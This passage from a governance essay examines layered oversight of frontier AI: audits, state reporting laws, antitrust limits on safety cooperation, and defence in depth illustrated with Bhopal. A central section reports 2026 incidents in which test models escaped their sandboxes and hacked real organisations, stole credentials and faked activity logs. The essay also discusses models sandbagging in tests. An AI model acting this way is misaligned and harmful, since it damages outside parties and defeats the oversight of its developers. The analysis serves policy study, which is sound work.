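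Some proposals would go further and let the government stop or restrict AI models. A House bill from July would authorise it to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Anthropic proposed in June that the government should be able to block or reverse releases that fail safety tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A week earlier, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had proposed that a federal agency be required to evaluate models before release, but without the power to block them. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

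### Can anyone carry out the audits?

The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's plan argues that its main requirements depend on methods that don't exist yet. There are no agreed tests for loss of control, or even for skill at hacking, and no established group of certified assessors. The plan also leaves terms such as "severe risk" undefined and reduces liability to a single principle. Congress could abolish state laws in a day, but building the federal system to replace them would take years, and there might be no working rules in the meantime.

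This is a strong objection to freezing state laws early but a weaker one to audits, because some audits need little new science. An auditor can compare the coding agent's release with the developer's framework, check whether the filters cover every customer, and ask why the testers ran a test four times and reported only one score. METR's researcher found real gaps in Anthropic's monitoring without waiting for an official method. Certifying that the agent is safe is much harder, and an auditor who offered to do that today would be promising too much. It would make sense to require the simpler checks first, add harder ones as the methods improve, and keep the state laws until the federal system works.

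The commentary also questions whether the work needs a private industry, since with only about five leading developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent. Using them would avoid the problem of companies paying their own auditors, but the government would have to compete with those companies for staff.

Some US states have begun to prepare for private AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. One sets up working groups to develop standards for auditors, and the other creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from carrying out AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

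Auditors will also need records to check. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the FRONTIER Act but argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. SB 53, for example, makes a developer keep, for five years, the unredacted versions of what it publishes, but doesn't expressly require test logs or a record of who objected to a release. If the coding agent's developer wrote up its decision for the auditor a year later, it might describe the head of risk's objection as a minor concern that everybody had resolved.

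### When safety cooperation looks like collusion

The accord commits the companies to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. Rivals who meet to discuss their products risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. This is a problem for any design that relies on cooperation. If six developers share a method for testing filters, a court would probably weigh the benefits and see little harm to competition. An agreement that nobody will release a stronger coding agent before March would look much more like a restriction on output. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

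Guidance from regulators would probably be enough to let companies share tests and incident reports with little legal risk. It would be less reassuring for a joint delay, the kind of cooperation that Anthropic's collective action argument calls for. The accord doesn't remove the antitrust risk, because encouragement from the White House doesn't by itself exempt companies from antitrust law. A law that set the same limit on hacking skill for every developer would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another.

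## How did the layers perform when AI agents entered outside systems in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies were measuring how well their models could hack, as the coding agent's developer would before a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off their usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The models were supposed to attack practice targets in a closed environment, but some reached the internet and attacked real ones.

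| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July, at Hugging Face | From April, at three organisations | Date not public by 7 August |
| Discovery | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July | Anthropic's own review, 24 July | Date not public by 7 August |
| Notice to those affected | 20 July | 27 July | Date not public by 7 August |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 5 August, after a press report |
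| Harm | Stolen credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories | Stolen credentials; access to several hundred rows of real data | Reported changes to a company's internal systems |

### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several chances to prevent it.

- *26 May*: some agents get onto the internet without permission, and others use leaked accounts to write to Hugging Face. Around this time an internal team notices forbidden internet access and sees an agent using a makeshift message board.
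- *27 June*: a security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that they needn't stop the test.
- *5 July*: responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline and fix the weaknesses they know about.
- *7 July*: the hacking tests resume, and agents are back on the internet the next day.
- *11 to 13 July*: agents break into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to their test.
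- *17 July*: a day after Hugging Face announces the attack, OpenAI contacts it as a customer to ask whether its own data is safe.
- *19 and 20 July*: another alert leads OpenAI to the connection.

So some staff had noticed a problem weeks earlier, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand what the agents' messages meant. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after somebody had alerted the FBI.

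OpenAI stopped training and running the main model involved on 25 July. It has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning from internal coding to research and testing, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It is also defining who may order a shutdown, and it expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The pause rule seems more important than the monitoring, because the June alert came two weeks before the break-in and the test carried on.

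### Anthropic's search of its logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that staff searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have got online, whether or not it did. They stopped all hacking tests on 23 July, the first day of the search. By the next day they had found six runs in which models had broken into three organisations. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for at least twelve weeks.

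The tests ran in an environment provided by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a company's database and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used. A newer research model broke into a third company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents can't show that newer models behave better.

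Anthropic promised more continuous monitoring of its tests and closer checks on outside testers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt to training. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by late September. The AI Incident Database lists one from that month involving an early version of Opus 4.6, an older model than those in the other three cases, so the July search probably missed it.

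### What Meta has disclosed

Meta's case became public through the press. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had changed a company's internal systems. Meta confirmed a break-in the same day and blamed a misconfiguration by its testing vendor, Irregular. According to Shepparton News, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", apparently meaning the one behind Anthropic's cases. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links OpenAI to Irregular too, but the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own environment.

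On 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta asking for a timeline, including when it had detected the break-in and when it had told the affected company (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She also asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency, and gave it until 7 September to reply. When she wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published much of their own timelines.

### Had anyone foreseen it?

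OpenAI had foreseen part of the risk, since it designed the test environment to prevent unauthorised network activity. Ariel Herbert-Voss, its first security hire, had worked on what happens when models cheat their way through the systems they run on, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company's defences were not ready for agents that found previously unknown flaws and shared them with each other. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

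Anthropic admits that a test containing only fictional targets can look low-risk, and that it now has to assess such tests differently. Meta's 2025 framework listed an automated break-in at a well-protected company among its threat scenarios, but this didn't lead anyone to make sure that a model under test was offline.

The safety frameworks focused on releases. OpenAI's 2025 version required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, and Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Yet models can be most dangerous during tests, when their safeguards are off. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. In July, that setup protected OpenAI's customers but not Hugging Face.

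OpenAI seems to have applied its limits to internal work more strictly afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the company said its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. A framework for the coding agent should work the same way, with limits that apply during testing as well as at launch.

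### Who knew before the public?

No outside auditor is known to have caught any of these break-ins. Irregular was the outsider best placed to notice them in Anthropic's cases, but it didn't know about its own misconfiguration. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's incident only after the company had found it, and on restrictive terms. Mission Local reports that their review covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their report is good evidence about the models, but it can't settle whether managers should have stopped the tests.

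On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on new controls, but it hasn't said when the committee first heard about the agents' behaviour. The committee may have heard nothing before the break-in, since even the leaders handling incidents hadn't understood the warnings. Anthropic's account doesn't mention its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

It is also unclear when the authorities became involved. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, but KQED's account of the statement gives no dates. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says his office has been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). "The start" could mean before the announcement or just after it.

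### Why no reporting law applied

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law didn't cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either, according to Mission Local.

In July, Arnold and Llerena argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the OpenAI incident was probably outside all three state laws. Nobody had suffered the kinds of harm the laws list, which left only the duty to report deceptive models, and it wasn't yet clear whether the agents had hidden their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case that OpenAI had to report, but the duty also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition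 to meet. They object that officials often need a report to find out whether such conditions are met.

SB 53 does cover internal use in another way. Cal OES, the same emergency office, receives summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models. But these summaries won't cover a test environment that the developer never assessed.

A broader law could have helped, although it wouldn't by itself have made OpenAI notice the break-in sooner, because the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. If the internal team's observations in late May had counted as a discovery, OpenAI would have had to report them by about 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. A state official might have done no more with the report than OpenAI's own staff did, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and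 send it to a senior person for approval.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The emergency office replied that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. OpenAI now wants a stronger law too, although it opposed the original (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

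### What the affected organisations could claim

Hugging Face probably has the strongest claim in negligence. After the warnings of May, June and early July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a break-in. Because OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, the platform's terms might support a contract claim. But the two companies have cooperated closely, and Hugging Face's chief executive has publicly thanked OpenAI.

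The organisations in Anthropic's cases had no known contract with the company, so they would have to rely on tort law. Anthropic concedes in its account that checking the internet connection beforehand and watching the logs could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, which would help the organisations' claims. Anthropic and Meta might in turn have claims against Irregular, depending on contracts that aren't public.

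These claims are of little use to a victim that doesn't know about the break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it publicly disclosed the break-ins. Liability can even discourage companies from searching for break-ins as Anthropic did, just as it can discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

### Was this the system working?

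There is a reasonable case that it was. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, and OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, far sooner than a 15-day deadline would have required. Anthropic began its search two days later, and within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement all three companies had disclosed incidents. OpenAI also said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research systems, a real disadvantage for a company competing with other developers.

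The opposing case is that discovery came late and brought no penalty. Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did, Anthropic's logs went unread for months, and Meta spoke after journalists had the story. Disclosure was also incomplete. Mission Local notes that in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI hadn't made public. By then, fifteen states had demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama had issued a subpoena and California had opened an investigation, but none of this is known to have led to a fine.

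The three disclosures deserve different amounts of credit. Hugging Face's investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so it might well have identified the culprit without OpenAI's help. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, so its report is the best evidence that a developer will volunteer bad news, while Meta's statement is weak evidence of that. All three cases support the second reading for the period before 21 July, when the layers that were supposed to catch a problem either missed it or failed to act on it.

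The known cases may also be a small share of the total. KQED noted in July that other developers' silence didn't mean they had had no incidents. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also attacked real people and organisations during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. By late September, according to Mills, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may be trivial, and it isn't clear from the total how many involved outside systems.

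## Do the layers fail independently of one another?

Before the break-ins of July 2026, several of OpenAI's layers failed to detect the danger or respond to it. This should rarely happen if layers fail for unrelated reasons, because another layer will usually catch a problem that gets past the first. But if one fault can defeat several layers at once, the stack is much weaker than the number of layers suggests.

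### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

*Defence in depth* means protecting a dangerous system with several safeguards rather than relying on just one. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) recommend it for frontier AI in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*. They cite the US nuclear regulator's definition, which includes an easily overlooked requirement that the safeguards be independent. It calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense".

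They also describe a near miss from January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation process. It had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

The best-known picture of defence in depth is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace it to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added holes. Rob Lee, an air safety investigator, later suggested the comparison to Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard and each hole is a weakness in it. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice.

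Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work. Others are *latent conditions*, such as poor training, which can exist for years before they matter. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, therefore recommended improving the conditions people work in and building defences that prevent errors or limit their effects. Giving the coding agent's testers only an hour for a hacking test would be a latent condition.

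### What a shared fault does to the arithmetic

Suppose the developer has five layers, from risk assessment to external audit, and each misses 20 percent of the agent's dangerous flaws. If they fail independently, the share of flaws that gets past all five is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

That is 0.032 percent, or about 1 flaw in 3,100.

Now suppose that in 5 percent of cases a single fault blinds all five layers, perhaps because the agent underperformed in a test they all rely on. Each layer still misses 20 percent of flaws overall. Its miss rate in the other 95 percent of cases, *m*, must therefore satisfy:

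0.05 + 0.95 × *m* = 0.20

So *m* is 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.158. A flaw gets through whenever the shared fault occurs, and otherwise only if all five layers happen to miss it:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158⁵ ≈ 0.0501

About 5 percent of flaws now get through, roughly 157 times as many as before. Almost all of them get through because of the shared fault.

| How often the shared fault occurs | Flaws that get past all five layers | Compared with independent layers |
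|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.032% | Same |
| 1% of cases | 1.03% | 32 times as many |
| 5% of cases | 5.01% | 157 times as many |
| 20% of cases | 20% | 625 times as many |

In the last row the layers always fail together, so five layers catch no more flaws than one. Checking each layer's record separately wouldn't show how often they fail together, because each layer misses 20 percent of flaws in every row.

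Even the independent case overstates the protection the governance stack gives, because it assumes that every layer could catch every flaw. For many flaws, only one or two layers could. Contract terms can't reveal that a hacking score is wrong, for example, and an auditor who only checks compliance won't notice that the limit is too high.

### Bhopal

In December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a reaction that released toxic gas. *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities* (Eckerman and Børsen, 2018) reports that more than 500,000 people were exposed and that between 3,000 and 10,000 died within the first weeks. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) and the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) describe the condition of the plant's several safeguards against such a leak.

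| Safeguard | Condition at the time |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration to keep the chemical below 5°C | Off, to save money |
| High-temperature alarm, set to sound at 11°C | Managers had raised the threshold to 20°C |
| Scrubber to neutralise escaping gas | Under maintenance, and too small for this leak |
| Flare tower to burn off gas | Disconnected, and too small for this leak |
| Water curtain to knock down gas | Reached at most 50 feet; the gas escaped at 108 feet |

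If each of these five safeguards had been out of action one day in ten, independently of the others, all five would have been out together about once in 270 years. But their failures were not independent. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, explain that financial and other pressures led the plant to cut maintenance, turn off safety devices and hire less qualified staff. Demand for the chemical had fallen, and managers had halved the number of maintenance and operating workers.

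The human layers failed too. Union Carbide's own auditors had found many of the problems two years before the leak, but nobody made sure the plant fixed them. A year before the leak, the engineer in charge of the unit resigned over falling safety standards, but the resignation led to no changes.

The scrubber and flare tower would have been too small even if they had been working, so cost-cutting doesn't explain everything. Union Carbide's lawyers blamed a saboteur for the water in the tank, but that wouldn't explain why the refrigeration was off.

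A struggling AI developer could end up in a similar position without anyone deciding to make the coding agent unsafe. It might shorten the hacking tests, leave alerts unread, hire a cheaper auditor and keep a suspicious customer who pays well. Each decision would seem like a small saving to the person who made it.

### Critics and defenders of the model

Leveson and Stephanopoulos call the Swiss cheese model "totally inadequate" for accidents in which a common cause defeats several barriers. Others criticise the model as static. Safeguard's *Pure reason*, a magazine article on Reason's legacy, objects that the model can't show safety wearing away over time, although Reason did once draw a mouse nibbling at a slice. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker worries that such models lead people to check each part of a system and overlook the whole.

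An accident can also happen when no part has failed. Leveson and Stephanopoulos describe a chemical reactor in England whose designers programmed its computer to respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving the controls as they were. Catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when it detected low oil in a gearbox. The computer followed its instructions and kept the flow low, so the reactor overheated. The AI companies' tests in 2026 had a similar weakness, because turning off a model's safeguards was reasonable only if the test environment had no route to the internet.

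The sociologist Andrew Hopkins defends Reason's model against Leveson, who compared it to a row of falling dominoes. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) replies that one domino knocks over the next, whereas Reason expected the second barrier to hold when the first failed. He concedes that real barriers are often not fully independent, but says this "is not the fault of the model". He also thinks major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were not, and that a few organisational causes may explain why they were missing, which is close to Leveson's own account of Bhopal.

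Larouzee and Le Coze add that the critics mostly attack the simplified drawing from 2000. In a 1993 version, Reason included a separate path by which management decisions weaken barriers directly. Larouzee and Le Coze also suspect that some critics have a commercial interest in replacing the model, though Reason himself co-directed a consulting firm.

Hopkins seems right about what Reason meant, but most people know only the drawing. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly health-care quality specialists, who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make a system safer, 89 percent chose plugging a hole and 32 percent chose adding a slice. The questionnaire didn't offer keeping the holes from lining up as an option. Yet AHRQ's *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from the US health-care quality agency, notes that in health care the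 holes line up more often than independent holes would.

### What the AI layers have in common

At least four faults could affect several layers of an AI developer's stack together.

| Shared fault | How it spreads | Where it has least effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer reads the same evaluations | A misleadingly low score goes into the safety case, and from there to the board, the auditor and the insurer | Contract terms, because the developer can suspend an abusive customer whatever the score |
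| The company writes its own framework and chooses its auditor | If the limit is too high, a dangerous release still complies with it | Liability, because courts apply their own standard of reasonable care |
| Everyone feels the same commercial pressure | Managers want the launch, investors want growth, and directors and staff may own shares | Liability, because the hospital gains nothing from the launch |
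| There are few experts, and they move between developers, auditors and government | Reviewers share assumptions with the people they review, and may want to work for them | Victims, who can notice a break-in without knowing much about AI |

The shared evaluations are probably the biggest problem, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. An auditor who repeats the developer's hacking test will get a second score, but that score may be wrong for the same reason.

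Rules against conflicts of interest don't solve the problem created by the shortage of experts. Honest reviewers who learned the subject at the same few organisations can still share a mistaken belief, such as that an hour is long enough for a hacking test.

Courts and victims are the least exposed to these faults, but they act only after the harm. Hugging Face discovered the attack on it, which is a good reason to listen to victims, but catching a problem during testing is better than waiting for victims to find it.

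### Correlated failures in technical methods

AI researchers also combine several methods for making models safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether those methods fail in the same circumstances. They point out that ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

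They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the cheaper methods turned out to have much the same weaknesses:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles.
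- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor.

Weak-to-strong generalisation and training on AI feedback are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of them. All three depend on similar training and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. A developer that used all three would therefore gain less protection than it might expect.

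Other combinations look better, such as *debate* with *representation engineering*. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's comparison, the only condition that clearly makes both fail is a model generalising from its safety training in dangerous ways. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others. However, the two methods with the fewest weaknesses would also be the most expensive for developers or reduce performance the most.

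Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". It rests on their judgement rather than measured failure rates, and it does not cover governance. But the arithmetic applies to institutions as it does to anything that can fail, and so does the approach of listing the conditions and checking which layers would still work under each one. Technical and institutional layers can also fail together. A model that behaves well only in training and testing would defeat most of the technical methods and mislead every board and auditor who relied on the test results.

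Comparing training methods to layers of governance is only an analogy, so if three training methods have the same weaknesses, that is no evidence that a board and an auditor do. The people on a board or an audit team can notice that another layer has failed and step in, but they can also take less care because they know another layer exists.

### How one layer can weaken another

The worker who washed the pipes at Bhopal reportedly knew that the valves leaked, but he didn't check whether anyone had sealed off the pipe, because that was the maintenance department's job. *Engineering a Safer World* also discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized after leaving port with its bow doors open. The first officer was supposed to check that a crew member had closed them, but left early to keep to the schedule.

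An auditor might likewise trust the developer's testers, and the board might relax because there is an auditor. Two reviewers who each miss 20 percent of flaws let 4 percent through (0.2²). If the company adds a third and all three relax until each misses 40 percent, 6.4 percent get through (0.4³), so the extra reviewer has made the agent less safe even though their misses are independent.

Audits can also encourage box-ticking. If staff know the auditor will read six documents, they will work hard on those six. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a checklist for auditing management that started with hundreds of questions in the 1970s and has grown since. One question is whether top executives showed concern for safety through "vigorous, visible personal action". Such a list can be useful, but it relies on somebody having already thought of every possible error. The coding agent's developer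 could pass every item even if nobody had asked how a criminal might use the agent.

Legal penalties can weaken the layers inside the company. If fear of lawsuits discourages staff from writing frank memos about risks, the board and the auditor lose those warnings too. Fines for breaking a safety framework encourage companies to make vague promises in it. Both effects reduce the benefit of adding liability or fines, though neither is a good reason to abolish them.

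More monitoring can mean more false alarms. The siren at Bhopal sounded 20 to 30 times a week for various purposes, so people couldn't tell a real emergency from a routine event. Staff who have to check 500 honest customers to find nine criminal resellers may stop looking carefully.

Most of this evidence comes from accidents in other industries, so it is better for showing that these effects exist than for estimating how large they are in AI companies.

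### Making the layers more independent

Suppose the developer wants to improve the five layers that share a fault in 5 percent of cases.

| Change | Flaws that get past every layer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0% |
| Add a sixth layer that misses 20% of flaws and has the same shared fault | 5.0% |
| Add a sixth layer that misses 50% of flaws but doesn't have the shared fault | 2.5% |
| Free one of the five layers from the shared fault | 1.0% |
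| Free two of the five | 0.2% |

A mediocre check that fails for its own reasons is worth far more here than a good one that repeats the others' mistake.

The most valuable change is probably to have some layers rely on separate evidence. An auditor could build its own practice network and keep it secret from the developer. This would expose a badly designed test, but the agent might still recognise any practice network as a test. Logs of real use and reports from organisations that have suffered attacks would be more independent, but they are available only after release.

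An auditor paid from a central pool has less reason to please the developer, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that this kind of separate funding can help. For the same reason, the bonus of the company's own head of risk shouldn't depend on the launch.

*Separate reporting lines* let someone else act on a warning if one recipient ignores it. Under the White House accord, the internal team and the external auditor report to the same board committee, so both warnings are wasted if the committee does nothing. If the auditor also had to send its report to a regulator, the committee could no longer suppress it.

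The developer can also use *different methods*. If the agent held back in every hacking test, selling it only to closely vetted customers would still limit the damage.

Independence has drawbacks. An auditor who kept a distance from Anthropic would have struggled to find the gaps that METR's researcher found from inside. If the people responsible for different layers never talk, they also can't warn one another. It would make sense for them to share raw information but form their judgements separately. For example, the auditor could receive the security engineer's memo and the test logs, but write down a first opinion before reading the company's safety case.

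The developer could look for shared faults by planting flaws, such as a filter turned off for one customer, and recording which layers miss them. With 50 planted flaws, the chance that any flaw would get past all five layers is less than 2 percent if the layers are independent, but about 92 percent if a shared fault makes them all fail in 5 percent of cases. This test works only if the planted flaws include the kind that all the layers miss, and the people choosing the flaws may overlook that kind too.
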